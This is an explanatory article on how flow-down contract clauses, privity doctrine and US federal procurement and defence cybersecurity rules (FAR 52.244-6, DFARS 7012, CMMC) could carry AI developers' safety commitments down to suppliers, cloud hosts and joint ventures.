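# Flow-down clauses and AI safety commitments: binding subcontractors, cloud hosts and joint ventures

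## What a flow-down clause does and why it is needed

A flow-down clause is a contract term that requires a company to impose a given obligation on its subcontractors or partners. The US government uses these clauses to reach firms it never deals with directly, and similar clauses appear in data-protection contracts and in the codes that retailers write for their factories. AI developers have a similar problem because they make promises about safety, but other companies store, run, test or sell their models.

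Suppose a developer promises to review how people use its model and to look for signs of weapons work. It then offers the model through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies the developer's software into an account that AWS's own staff own and operate. The developer cannot access that account, so it cannot see the logs or what customers type and receive. This protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents the developer from carrying out its promised review there by itself. AWS has its own abuse detection, but the developer's public promise does not oblige AWS to run it in any particular way.

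Many of these promises are in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The policy might cover testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model. The developer writes the policy alone, and its partners do not sign it.

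A developer's leverage differs a lot between three kinds of partner. A supplier sells the developer something it needs, such as labelled data, software or outside testing, and the developer can take its business elsewhere. A cloud host stores and runs the model in its data centres, and the developer may depend on it for both computing power and sales. A joint venture is a business that the developer sets up with another firm, and that firm has a say in the decisions, so neither of them is really a subcontractor.

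### Privity

The legal obstacle is privity, the rule that, in general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 4 in essence*, a summary of a textbook chapter, explains that an outsider cannot sue for a benefit under a contract, even if the parties meant the outsider to have it, and that the parties cannot impose a burden on an outsider. So a developer's promise to its customers about logging does not bind its cloud host.

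There are exceptions. A company that intentionally or recklessly induces someone else to break a contract can face damages or an injunction, as Oxford University Press notes. A host that knew of a developer's contractual promise and pressed the developer to break it might be in trouble on that ground. A host that simply ran the model in its usual way probably would not be. (A published safety framework may not be a contract with anyone, in which case there is no contract to induce a breach of.)

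The US defence department has long had to deal with privity. *Contractual Flow-Down Clauses* (Kaye, Cuda and Wu, 2018), a study ordered by Congress, describes how major weapons programmes divide the work. The prime contractor, which contracts directly with the government and is responsible to it for the whole programme, often accounts for only 10–20% of the cost. Subcontractors do the rest, at several tiers. A first-tier firm builds a major subsystem with parts from a second-tier firm, which buys raw materials from a third-tier firm. The government has a contract only with the prime contractor.

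Flow-down clauses get around this without breaking the rule. The government puts a clause in the prime contract, the prime contractor puts it in its subcontracts, and the first-tier subcontractors put it in theirs. Each contract binds only the two parties that signed it. Kaye and colleagues note that, in theory, the chain can continue for any number of tiers.

### The parts of a clause

A 1911 tyre contract, which the House of Lords examined in *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Co Ltd v Selfridge & Co Ltd* (1915), shows the parts of a flow-down clause. Dunlop sold tyres to a wholesaler, Dew & Co., whose core obligation was not to sell below Dunlop's list prices. Dew could sell to other motor traders at a discount, but such a sale triggered a duty to pass the clause on. Before giving the discount, Dew had to get the trader's written undertaking to keep to the same prices and terms on resale. Dew also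 had a reporting duty to forward these undertakings to Dunlop on demand. The remedy was £5 for every tyre, cover or tube that Dew sold in breach.

The terms that the judges recounted do not include a right of audit, which an AI developer would probably miss most. An audit lets the developer, or someone it trusts, check directly instead of relying on a report whose contents the partner chooses. If a host keeps developers out of the accounts where their models run, a contract that requires reports but gives no right of audit leaves the developer relying on the host's word.

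Drafters also need to decide what triggers the clause. In federal contracting, the trigger may depend on the subcontract's value, how the subcontractor is paid or the nature of the goods and services, according to *When in Doubt, Flow It Down*, a guide from the accounting firm GRF CPAs & Advisors. Contract value would be a poor trigger for model security, since a small maintenance contract can give a technician access to the same servers as a large one. A trigger based on custody makes more sense. The clause would then apply to any firm that holds a usable copy of the weights or can read users' prompts.

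A flow-down clause also obliges the subcontractor to repeat it in contracts at the next tier. Without that duty, the clause binds only the first subcontractor. Some AI licences already contain such a term. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) offers a template licence that lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who modifies or redistributes the software to keep the list in place. The paper compares this with the GPL, a software licence that keeps code open in the same way. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found such "responsible AI" licences on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%.

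### Who can enforce it

The judges treated Dew as having done everything Dunlop had asked. Dew supplied tyres to Selfridge, the department store, which sold them to its own customers below list price. Selfridge had signed an agreement to respect the list prices and to pay Dunlop a penalty for each breach. Dunlop sued on that agreement and lost. In the sale that Lord Sumner traced day by day, Selfridge signed only after the customer had his tyre, and backdated the agreement. He set the backdating aside because both sides wanted to know whether such an agreement bound Selfridge to Dunlop at all.

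Lord Haldane gave two grounds. First, only a party to a contract can sue on it, and Dunlop was not a party to the agreement between Dew and Selfridge. Second, even if Dew had been acting as Dunlop's agent, English law enforces a promise of that kind only for someone who has given something in return, and Dunlop had given Selfridge nothing. Lord Dunedin agreed with the result, though he disliked that it let a person "snap his fingers at a bargain deliberately made".

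Dunlop had no claim against Dew either. Dew's duty was to obtain the undertaking, and it had done so, using Dunlop's own form. As Lord Sumner pointed out, Dew had never promised that the undertaking would be binding. So a clause can pass down the chain exactly as written and still leave the company at the top with nobody to sue. To avoid this, the middle party can accept liability for what its subcontractor does, whether or not it has put the right words in the subcontract. A developer would want that promise from its cloud host.

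Ordinarily, the next party up the chain enforces the contract. Dew could have sued Selfridge, but it had lost little or nothing by the cheap sales and might not have bothered. The Oxford summary describes this as a legal "black hole", in which the outsider who bears the loss can't sue, and the party who can sue gets no substantial remedy because it has lost nothing. The same could happen if a host's data-centre contractor skimps on logging. If nothing has gone wrong yet, the host has little to claim, and the developer can't sue the contractor because its contract is with the host.

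One solution is to make the outsider a third-party beneficiary, someone with a right to enforce a contract that others have signed. England changed its law on this with the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, and the explanatory notes by the Lord Chancellor's Department set out the test. The outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly says he can. He can also enforce a term that purports to benefit him, unless the contract, properly read, shows that the parties did not intend him to have that right. Either way, the contract must identify him by name, class or description, but he need not exist yet. The notes give the example of a company that has not been incorporated. The courts can award him the usual remedies for breach of contract. The parties normally need his consent to change the contract in a way that affects his right, unless an express term lets them do so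 without it.

Leaving aside how competition law now treats fixed resale prices, Selfridge's signed promise to pay Dunlop would seem to pass this test easily. A subcontract between a cloud host and its own contractor could likewise name the developer, or "any developer whose weights are on these machines". American law usually distinguishes intended beneficiaries, who may be able to enforce a contract, from incidental ones, who ordinarily cannot, according to UpCounsel, a commercial legal site. The parties can add a clause that prevents outsiders from suing them under the contract, and a cloud company's lawyers would presumably ask for one.

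A regulator, by contrast, can act against a lower-tier firm whatever the contracts contain if a statute gives it power over that firm, as European data-protection law does with firms that handle personal data for others. Where no such statute exists, the firm is bound only by its contract.

### Mandatory and discretionary clauses

The American Bar Association's guide to federal subcontracts calls a flow-down clause mandatory when the clause itself, a statute or a regulation requires the prime contractor to include it in first-tier subcontracts, and sometimes in lower-tier ones. Many clauses of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, are mandatory in this sense. The guide also recommends other clauses because they protect one of the parties.

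Calling these clauses "discretionary" can be misleading, because a prime contractor may need some of them to protect itself. Gallacher (2024), in *GovCon 101*, a lawyer's training course, puts a category of "necessary" clauses between the mandatory ones and the rest. Kaye and colleagues give the example of the government's right to end a prime contract for its own convenience. No rule requires the prime to put the same term in its subcontracts, but a prime that leaves it out may lose its customer and still have no right to end the subcontract. Similarly, an AI developer that promises to withdraw a model if it finds a serious danger may be unable to keep that promise unless its contract with the host gives it a right to have the model taken down.

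Primes seem to use their discretion freely. Kaye and colleagues compared prime contracts and first-tier subcontracts in five weapons programmes. In one, the prime contract had 123 FAR clauses and the subcontract had 97, of which 27 came from the prime's own standard terms. In another, the subcontract had 50% more FAR clauses than the prime contract. The study found no clear misuse, but its sample was small and came from large firms that agreed to take part, and their first-tier subcontractors knew defence work well.

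Subcontractors have reason to resist extra clauses, since each one is another way to be in breach. *Flow-Down Clauses*, by the law firm Blank Rome, describes a tug of war in which prime contractors pass down as many clauses as they can and subcontractors try to keep the number low. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the defence department has since forbidden primes to add federal clauses to subcontracts for commercial products and services unless a regulation specifies them.

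No mandatory list of flow-down clauses covers a developer's voluntary commitments unless a law or a customer's contract creates one. Whether a cloud host accepts those commitments depends on negotiation.

The parties must also decide whether to copy a clause in full, refer to it by number, or write something with substantially the same effect. In a training course for contractors, Carter and Starling (2024) warn that citing a list of clauses is easy but brings in too much and can produce terms that contradict each other. A federal clause also sets out what the "Contractor" owes the "Government", and those are the wrong parties for a subcontract, so Carter and Massoudi (2023) advise adding a preface under which "Government" means the contractor and "Contractor" means the subcontractor.

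Copying a safety framework word for word would work especially badly. If a hosting contract repeated a sentence such as "we will decide whether our safeguards are sufficient before release" with the names switched, the host would make that decision instead of the developer. It would be better to pass on the substance by requiring that only named staff may reach the weights, that the host logs every access, and that the developer can see the log. The host could then use its own tools. The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the host's version is equivalent, whereas a word-for-word copy at least provides a fixed text from which to argue.

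### How much gets lost on the way down

If each tier passes the clause on correctly 90% of the time, 90% of first-tier contracts carry it, 81% of second-tier contracts (0.9 × 0.9), and about 73% of third-tier contracts (0.9³ = 0.729). For 90% of third-tier contracts to carry the clause, each tier would have to pass it on correctly about 96.5% of the time.

These figures are hypothetical and assume that the tiers are independent, so that a firm bound by the clause always has a 90% chance of passing it on, whatever the chain. Real chains may do better. If careful firms run nine chains in ten and always pass the clause on, while the tenth chain drops it at once, 90% of third-tier contracts carry it. Real chains may also do worse, because small firms far down the chain have fewer lawyers. With rates of 90%, 80% and 70% at successive tiers, only about half of third-tier contracts would have the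 clause.

Failures also tend to affect many contracts at once. All five primes in the study by Kaye and colleagues used standard contracts for their first-tier subcontractors, so a clause missing from a prime's template would be missing from all of its first-tier subcontracts and from the subcontracts below them. The template also makes the omission easy to fix if someone notices it.

Open-source AI provides data on how often a less demanding obligation is passed down. Common licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let anyone reuse a work on condition that they keep its copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) took datasets and models with compliant licence documentation and checked whether the works built on them kept the notice. They did in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (28%), and in 121 of 2,104 links from a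 model to an application (6%). If those rates were independent, fewer than 2% of applications would keep both notices. Yet among the 27 applications downstream of both a compliant dataset and a compliant model, 12 kept both. This hints that compliance is concentrated in certain supply chains, but 27 applications is a very small sample. The test also searched for matching text, so if a dataset and a model from the same publisher had the same notice, a single copy would count as keeping both.

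Use restrictions are closer to what a safety commitment would need, but the evidence about them is less clear. In an earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) judged that 35.5% of links from a model to an application broke the model's licence, mostly because an application under a permissive licence used a model with AI-specific restrictions. But the result depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. The figure was 3.2% with the European Union's compatibility table and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. A developer can also put a permissive licence on an application's own code and still include the model's terms alongside it, so the permissive licence alone does not prove that the restriction has gone.

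Nobody negotiates these licences, and the original licensor usually doesn't know who the final user is. A developer and its cloud host know each other and both have lawyers, so I expect them to lose far fewer clauses by accident but to leave out more of them deliberately.

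## Which federal procurement clauses must reach subcontractors

US federal rules require few flow-down clauses in subcontracts for commercial products or services, which are roughly those that private customers also buy. Access to an AI model and rented cloud computing usually qualify. An AI developer that sells to the government through another firm therefore has to accept far fewer federal clauses than a firm that builds part of a missile.

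### The list for commercial subcontracts

The main list of clauses that must reach subcontractors is in clause 52.244-6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025). Agencies put this clause in prime contracts for noncommercial products and services, such as a custom-built computer system.

The clause begins by defining "subcontract" to include a transfer of commercial products or services between divisions, subsidiaries or affiliates of the contractor, or of a subcontractor at any tier. A division can't normally make a contract with its own company, so without this definition a technology group could supply a model from one division, run it in another, and argue that there was no subcontract to put the clauses in.

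The list has 24 entries. Several ban particular suppliers, including the Russian software company Kaspersky, the Chinese company ByteDance and certain makers of telecommunications equipment and drones. Others protect whistleblowers, forbid human trafficking or speed up payments to small subcontractors. Many entries have their own conditions. The business ethics clause, for example, applies only if the subcontract exceeds a set value and lasts more than 120 days.

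No entry deals with testing an AI model, monitoring its use or protecting its weights. The closest is 52.204-21, which requires basic security for computer systems that hold non-public information from a federal contract. Subcontracts for off-the-shelf items are exempt. The published list is also out of date in places. It still includes an equal-opportunity clause based on Executive Order 11246, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

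The contractor may also add to the listed clauses "a minimal number of additional clauses necessary to satisfy its contractual obligations", but "minimal" is not defined. A prime contractor that had promised an agency to keep records of how an AI system was used could rely on this permission to pass the promise on to the developer, but the clause does not oblige the developer to agree.

The last paragraph of 52.244-6 requires the contractor to include the clause's terms, including that paragraph, in its subcontracts under the prime contract, so the same terms recur at each tier.

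If the prime contract is commercial, the published rules use a different clause, 52.212-5, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract Terms and Conditions Required To Implement Statutes or Executive Orders* (2026). Its flow-down list has 27 entries, most of them the same, and it also allows the contractor to add a minimal number of other clauses. But the list omits the basic security clause. No paragraph requires 52.212-5 itself to be included in subcontracts, so how far down the subcontracting chain each listed clause applies depends on that clause's own wording.

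Audit rights are also limited under the standard version of 52.212-5. It lets the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the prime contractor's records on many larger contracts, but it does not require the prime to pass this right down to subcontractors. An alternate version does, and it covers subcontractors' records too, so the government already has wording for a broader audit right.

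### Passing down everything

Many primes used to ignore the short list and pass down nearly every clause that might apply. Roberts and Debin, of the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describe this "kitchen sink" habit in *It's the Most Wonderful Time for New DOD Flow Down Policies* (2023). A prime that left out a mandatory clause risked a claim against it, while including an unnecessary one did it very little harm. Some primes added a preface under which any clause that did not apply was automatically deleted, so the subcontractor had to work out which clauses were left.

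The government had been trying for decades to cut the list of mandatory clauses. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Clause Flowdown*, a proposed rule with comments due in February 1996, would have reduced the number of clauses that prime contractors had to pass on. But prime contractors can still choose to add clauses that aren't on the mandatory list.

In November 2023, the defence department put its ban on adding federal clauses that are not required into clause 252.244-7000 of the DFARS, its supplement to the FAR. The ban covers commercial subcontracts at every tier. Before that change, as Crowell & Moring explain, defence prime contractors did not have to pass extra clauses to commercial subcontractors but could add a minimal number.

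Roberts and Debin give the example of a Buy American clause that binds the prime but is on neither flow-down list. A defence prime can no longer put that clause in a commercial subcontract, even if the subcontractor makes the goods the clause covers. Roberts and Debin suggest the prime might ask for a separate certificate saying where the goods were made. Crowell & Moring advise primes to write their own term on ending a subcontract early, since they can no longer pass down the government's termination-for-convenience clause.

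So the ban applies to the terms of federal clauses, and primes can still negotiate their own. A prime could require logging of an AI model's use, or reporting of a dangerous capability, as an ordinary commercial term. But it would lose a useful bargaining argument, because it could not tell the developer that federal rules require the term.

In theory, the department could treat passing down too many clauses as a breach of the prime contract, but Roberts and Debin doubt that it will do much to primes that do this. The ban covers only defence contracts, so a prime that also has civilian customers may need two sets of subcontract terms, or one set that meets the stricter defence rule.

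The Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense) *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44* moved the ban to a temporary clause, 252.244-7999, effective 1 February 2026. The new clause also flows down to each tier, so a second-tier firm may not add unlisted federal clauses to its own commercial subcontracts either.

### When a prime leaves out a mandatory clause

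A missing clause generally hurts the prime contractor first, since it still owes the government what it promised. Roberts and Debin list breach of contract among the risks, and note that flow-down has come up in several cases under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money. If an integrator forgets to pass on the ban on ByteDance's apps and the developer's staff use one on work devices, the agency can complain to the integrator, which may have no claim against the developer.

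Under the Christian doctrine, a court reads a mandatory clause into a federal prime contract that lacks it, if the clause expresses an important and long-standing part of procurement policy. The name comes from *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963). The army had cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and the contractor wanted the profit it would have made. The contract had no clause that let the government terminate for convenience, but regulations required one, so the court treated the contract as if it contained the clause.

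That reasoning does not fit a subcontract well. Federal officials can make contracts only within the limits set by regulation, and firms that deal with the government are supposed to know those limits. A subcontract is a bargain between two private firms, and the duty to include the clause falls on the prime. If a court read in a clause that the prime had mistakenly left out, the subcontractor would bear a burden it never accepted, so a prime would be unwise to count on a court doing so. The doctrine would be even less help with an AI developer's voluntary safety commitments, because it applies only when a regulation required the missing clause.

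### Consent to subcontracts

The government controls subcontracting mainly through the prime contractor. Some contracts, for example, require the prime to get consent from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency, before placing certain subcontracts.

The law firm Schwabe's *Part 44* (2025) compares the old and new rules on the consent clause line by line. The clause goes into contracts that reimburse the contractor's costs. It also goes into hourly contracts and fixed-price contracts with some work still unpriced, if either type exceeds the simplified acquisition threshold (generally $350,000 since October 2025). Commercial prime contracts are exempt.

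A prime contractor needs consent for fewer subcontracts if the government has approved its purchasing system, meaning its procedures for choosing and managing subcontractors. With that approval, it needs consent only for subcontracts that the contracting officer has singled out, for example because they are complex or involve a critical component. Without it, the prime needs consent for every subcontract that reimburses costs or pays by the hour, and for fixed-price subcontracts above a certain limit. For defence, the Coast Guard and NASA, that limit is the simplified acquisition threshold or 5% of the contract's estimated cost, whichever is greater. For other civilian agencies, it is the lesser of the two. On a $20 million contract, the limit would be $1 million for a defence prime and $350,000 for a civilian one.

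The government wants a say in who does the work without becoming a party to the subcontract. An officer who consents to a subcontract does not approve its terms unless the officer specifically says so. The rules also forbid the officer to consent to a subcontract that would require the officer to deal directly with the subcontractor.

For information technology in certain sensitive systems, the Department of War tells contracting officers to consider requiring consent to subcontracts because of supply-chain risk, and they can refuse consent for a particular source. That could keep a distrusted AI supplier out of a system, but it does much less to improve the behaviour of a supplier the department has allowed.

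### Reviews of the purchasing system

The government can also review a contractor's whole purchasing system. The published FAR instructed officials to consider a review once a contractor's expected government sales passed $25 million a year, excluding commercial sales and most competitive fixed-price work. According to Schwabe, the 2025 rewrite deleted that figure and lets the contracting officer decide based on the contractor's record and the size and complexity of its subcontracts. The Department of War has set its own figure of $50 million in expected sales over the next 12 months. Once an officer has decided on a review, officials consider at least every three years whether to hold another.

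Under the defence criteria, the contractor must ensure that its subcontracts contain all flow-down clauses and any other terms needed to carry out the prime contract. It must tell the government which subcontracts have clauses allowing a government audit, and ensure that those audits happen. It must also report when subcontracted work grows beyond 70% of the cost of a contract, which could matter to an integrator that adds only a little of its own software to someone else's model.

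If the review finds a serious weakness, the prime contractor has 30 days to respond. If the officer still finds a weakness, the officer disapproves the system, and the prime has 45 days to fix the problem or submit an acceptable plan. Where the contract has a further clause on business systems, the officer also withholds payments. This gives the prime a stronger incentive to include required clauses than the remote chance of a lawsuit does, because a missing clause can cost it money before anything goes wrong at the subcontractor. Crowell & Moring warn that excess clauses can also count against the prime, so it can no longer protect itself by passing down every clause.

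Still, a review mainly covers the prime's paperwork and procedures, so a reviewer can confirm that a subcontract contains a security clause without learning whether anyone secured the servers. The defence clause with these criteria goes mostly into contracts that also have the consent clause, so a firm that sells the department only commercial AI services may never face a full review.

### The FAR overhaul

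The government is rewriting the rules. A 2025 executive order told officials to keep only those parts of the FAR that a statute requires or that are essential to sound procurement. The government started with class deviations, which let an agency use new text before the published regulation changes. Nearly all agencies have adopted them, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

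According to Schwabe's comparison, the new text also bars contracting officers from requiring a contractor to apply an unlisted clause to commercial subcontractors or to its own divisions. The older text made an exception for clauses in line with customary commercial practice. Clause 52.244-6 remains, and the Department of Transportation's *DOT RFO Deviation Part 44* describes only "streamlining updates" to it. Its details keep changing, though, and the Department of Energy's *PF 2025-68 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 44* (2025) has carried a corrected version since 2 April 2026. A subcontract that cites the clause only by number may therefore leave the parties arguing about which version they meant.

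Permanent rules are to follow in 12 parts. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, published the first four proposals on 23 June 2026. One of them would make every section not required by statute expire after four years unless the council renewed it. Schwabe point out that an expired section would still remain in the regulation until another rulemaking removed it. Under that proposal, an AI safety clause would need renewal every four years if the council added it on its own initiative, but not if Congress required it.

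Four more proposals followed on 18 September, including those on commercial buying and subcontracting, with comments due by 19 October. They would abolish 52.212-5, as the class deviations already do. Instead, the instructions for each clause would state whether it applies to commercial purchases, according to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). An agency would generally need a deviation to add any other clause, including the proposed federal AI clause unless its instructions covered commercial purchases.

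The proposals are not yet in force. On 9 November 2026, Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, said the overhaul was "in the middle of being completed" (MeriTalk, *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems*, 2026). In the meantime, agencies buy under the class deviations.

### An AI service with three suppliers

Suppose a civilian agency hires an integrator, a firm that builds systems from other companies' products, to make a custom tool for sorting benefit claims. The integrator buys access to a model from a developer, and the developer rents servers from a cloud host. The agency pays the integrator by the hour and the contract is not commercial, so 52.244-6 applies. The agency also wants the integrator to log everything the model is asked and retest the model after each update.

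The table follows five of the integrator's obligations down the chain, using the published version of the clause.

| Obligation on the integrator | From integrator to developer | From developer to cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on Kaspersky and ByteDance products | Travel | Travel, if the hosting agreement counts as a subcontract |
| Basic security for computer systems | Travels if the developer will hold the agency's contract information, unless the purchase is off-the-shelf | Travels on the same conditions, if the hosting agreement counts as a subcontract |
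| Government's right to examine records | Stops | Stops |
| Government's right to terminate for convenience | Stops, unless the integrator negotiates its own version | Stops, unless the developer negotiates its own version |
| Logging and retesting of the model | Stops, unless the integrator adds it | Stops, unless the developer adds it |

The flow-down chain is weakest between the developer and its cloud host. The repeating paragraph covers subcontracts "awarded under this contract", but the developer probably signed its hosting agreement years earlier, to serve all its customers. The FAR's general definition of a subcontract covers contracts for supplies or services "for performance of" a prime contract or subcontract, which arguably could include or exclude a general hosting agreement. An integrator that needs to know should ask the developer which clauses its host has accepted.

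Logging and retesting are the requirements in the example that most resemble an AI developer's safety commitments, and neither binds the developer automatically. The integrator can add both to the subcontract, either among the minimal number of extra clauses it may flow down or as terms of its own. The developer would have to do the same with the host for any logging done on the host's machines. If either supplier insists on its standard terms, the integrator must find another supplier or break its promise to the agency.

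If the agency bought the tool as a commercial service, it would have even less control. The consent rules would not apply, and under the published 52.212-5 the contractor would not have to pass the basic security clause down to subcontractors. The September proposals could also leave more AI contracts outside the consent rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026), agencies could buy metered services such as cloud computing at a firm fixed price, and such contracts do not normally include the consent clause.

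A defence customer would change the example in two ways. The integrator could still ask the developer for logging and retesting, but it would have to write those terms itself, because the ban would stop it from using an unlisted federal clause. It would also have to include some defence clauses in the subcontract because their text requires it, including DFARS 252.204-7012, the department's main cybersecurity clause.

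## Defence cybersecurity clauses and their enforcement

The US defence department requires contractors to protect sensitive but unclassified information and to pass that duty to any subcontractor that handles it. For years it mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. It then created a certification scheme to check those assurances, but suspended the main part in July 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to become a general condition of winning contracts.

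### Which information the security clause covers

The main clause is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It protects technical information with a military or space use, such as engineering drawings, and other controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not secret but must be protected. The clause covers this information if the department marked it and supplied it for the contract, or if the contractor developed, received or stored it while doing the work, so it can apply even to unmarked drawings.

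A prime contractor must put the clause in every subcontract that will involve such information, whatever its price and even if it is commercial. The clause must also go into subcontracts for services that the government has designated as critical to moving or sustaining its forces. A final rule in the Federal Register (2016) exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf items.

The prime contractor must decide whether the information a subcontractor needs is still sensitive enough to be covered, and consult the contracting officer if necessary. If it is covered, the prime must pass the clause down "without alteration, except to identify the parties", so a subcontractor can't bargain for softer wording.

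The security rules are in a separate document, Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 2 has 110 requirements on matters such as who can log in, how the firm encrypts data and what system activity it records. Clause 7012 refers to whichever version is in force when the government invites bids, but ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting (DFARS 252.204-7012)* describes a temporary change that fixes the standard at Revision 2.

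A firm that wants to meet a requirement differently can apply to the department's chief information officer, who decides whether the alternative is equally effective. A subcontractor that applies must also notify the prime contractor or the next firm up the chain. An AI developer and its cloud host would likewise have to name someone to judge whether an alternative is equally effective, and the host might not want that to be the developer.

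### Outside cloud providers

A contractor that plans to keep covered information with an outside cloud provider must "require and ensure" that the provider meets security standards equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. FedRAMP is the government's scheme for approving cloud services, and Moderate is the middle of its three main levels. The contractor must also ensure that the provider follows the clause's rules on reporting incidents, preserving evidence and helping investigators.

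Because the contractor must "ensure" that its cloud provider's security meets the standard, it is in breach if that security falls short, even if the provider promised to comply. Dunlop's wholesaler, by contrast, had only to obtain Selfridge's signature. The defence contractor therefore has a reason to check the provider's security, or to choose a provider that the government has already approved.

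Suppose an engineer at a small supplier pastes a controlled drawing into a chatbot to ask about tolerances. The drawing is then on the servers of the company that runs the model. If that company is an outside cloud provider that does not meet the required standard, the supplier may be in breach of its defence contract, even if the chatbot company is unaware of clause 7012.

### Reporting incidents

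A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting covered information, or a system that holds it, must report it to the department within 72 hours. The definition of "incident" includes potential harmful effects, so the contractor must report even without proof that anything was taken. It must also look for signs of compromise on the affected machines and any others the intruder may have reached, keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the department's investigators access on request.

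A subcontractor makes this report directly to the department, even though the two have no contract. It must also give the report's number to the prime, or to the next firm up the chain, as soon as practicable. The clause does not entitle the prime to read the report. There are decent reasons for this, since the report may contain trade secrets and the two firms may compete for other work. But a prime that gets only the number learns little more than that an incident has occurred.

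An AI developer would need more than that from a host. If an intruder reached servers holding the developer's model weights, the developer would have to know quickly whether the intruder had taken a usable copy, because it might need to warn governments or change its plans for the model. The hosting contract would have to require the host to describe the incident.

### How the score works

Defence contractors score themselves on the 110 requirements and post the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. Under the department's scoring method, a firm starts at 110 and loses five, three or one points for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. The lowest possible score is −203.

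Two firms can both truthfully say that they meet 80% of the requirements and still have very different scores, because some requirements are worth more points than others. A firm that does not meet 22 one-point requirements scores 88. Another firm also does not meet 22, but ten of them are worth five points, four are worth three and eight are worth one, so it loses 50 + 12 + 8 = 70 points and scores 40.

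A firm needs a system security plan to get any score. The plan describes which computers hold the information, what they connect to and how the firm meets each requirement. Without it, an assessor doesn't know where to look, and the firm could leave its least secure computers out of the assessment.

A numerical score is more useful to a prime contractor than a general assurance of "adequate security", but a self-assessed score is reliable only if the firm is careful and honest. A firm can interpret a requirement too generously or falsely report the maximum score of 110.

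### Why the department added certification

In 2019, the department's Inspector General reported that contractors did not consistently implement the security requirements, although the deadline had passed at the end of 2017. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, presents the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as the department's response. The scheme began in 2020 and mostly checks compliance with rules that contractors had already accepted. The Inspector General's finding supports the case for checking, but it does not show how much checking would be worth paying for, because it gives no rate of non-compliance across the industry's about 200,000 firms.

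The first version of CMMC had five levels, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The department cut them to three after a review in 2021 and then spent several years writing the regulations. The revised version entered contracts in November 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments.

| CMMC level | Information on the firm's systems | Requirements | Who assesses | Position after 13 July 2026 |
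|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Basic non-public contract information | 15 | The firm, every year | In force |
| Level 2, self-assessed | CUI | 110 | The firm, every three years | In force |
| Level 2, third-party | Defence-related CUI | 110 | An accredited outside assessor, every three years | Suspended |
| Level 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

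At every level, a senior official must affirm each year that the firm still complies. A firm that passes an assessment but later stops complying must therefore admit it or submit a false affirmation.

The contract clause *252.204-7021 Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025) requires the prime contractor to pass down the correct level, which depends on what information the subcontractor will handle. Under the scheme's rules, a subcontractor with only basic contract information needs Level 1, and one with controlled unclassified information (CUI) needs at least Level 2. If the prime contract requires a third-party assessment, a subcontractor that handles CUI needs one too. If the prime contract requires Level 3, that subcontractor needs at least a third-party Level 2 assessment.

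Before awarding the subcontract, the prime must ensure that the subcontractor has a current status at that level. It must also ensure that the subcontractor affirms its compliance before the award and every year afterwards. The subcontractor has the same duties towards its own subcontractors. Off-the-shelf items are exempt.

Clause 7021 improves on clause 7012, which requires a prime to include the required terms in the subcontract but not to check whether the subcontractor can comply with them. Under clause 7021, a prime that awards the work before checking the subcontractor's status is itself in breach. But the clause gives the prime no right to inspect the subcontractor's systems. The prime relies on the recorded status, so the value of its check depends on who did the assessment.

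### The suspension of Phase 2

Phase 2, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have made third-party assessments a general condition of award for work involving CUI. On 13 July, the department suspended it and put all later stages on hold.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote that the scheme was "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand the defence industry quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). She blamed compliance costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated timetables for driving small firms and new entrants away from defence work, MeriTalk reported.

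CMMC assessors were in short supply. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The trade association ACRA reports the department's figure of more than 100,000 companies needing assessment. If each needed one every three years, there would be about 53 companies a year for every assessor, and because assessors normally work in teams, each would have to take part in more assessments than that. The scheme was to phase in over three years, so the companies would not all have needed assessment at once. But GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors, and the department had agreed to make one.

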